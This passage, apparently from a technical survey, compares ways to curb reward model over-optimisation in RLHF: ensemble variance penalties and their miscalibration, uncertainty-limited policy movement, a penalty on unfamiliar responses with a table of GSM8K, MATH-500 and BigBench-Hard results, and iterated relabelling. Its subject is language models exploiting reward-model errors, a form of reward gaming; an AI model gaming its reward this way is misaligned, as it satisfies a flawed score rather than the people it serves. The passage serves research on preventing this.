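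With β = 1, the penalty is half the variance, as in the table of three responses. The exact score for response 2 is 1.22, far above the −1.52 that the variance formula gives. The formula's result is below the lowest member's score of 1, so no weighted average of the five scores could produce it. For response 3, the exact score is −2.39, close to the formula's −2.32. The variance formula therefore penalizes a response far too much when one member scores it much higher than the others do, though this is also the case in which caution matters most.

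Whether to subtract or add the variance is also a choice. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment gives the mean plus variance/(2β), which rewards disagreement between the models. Subtracting the variance is meant to protect against the worst case. They also warn that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%, and that the penalty helps only if the variance reflects real ignorance about the reward.

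*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment (2025)* uses the variance to restrict how far the language model may move from the original on responses where the reward is uncertain, rather than to change the score. This has the same weakness when the ensemble members share an error, because the variance is then small and the restriction is loose.

Another approach is to penalise unfamiliar responses even if the reward models agree about them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a single reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's prediction error tends to be large on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of it from the reward.

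They trained the second network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested the method on that set and two others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system chose among 512 responses.

| Problems | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
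| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward alone had reached 79.3% with fewer responses, before over-optimisation set in. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response worked best, so using the reward model made the results worse. These results come from a weak reward model and a small language model, and the table doesn't include an ensemble. The method also can't detect a bad response that looks typical.

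New labels can directly correct an error that the models share. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF (2025)* studied repeated rounds of judging the latest language model's responses and retraining the reward model on those judgements. A stronger reward model made the judgements in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true reward. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.
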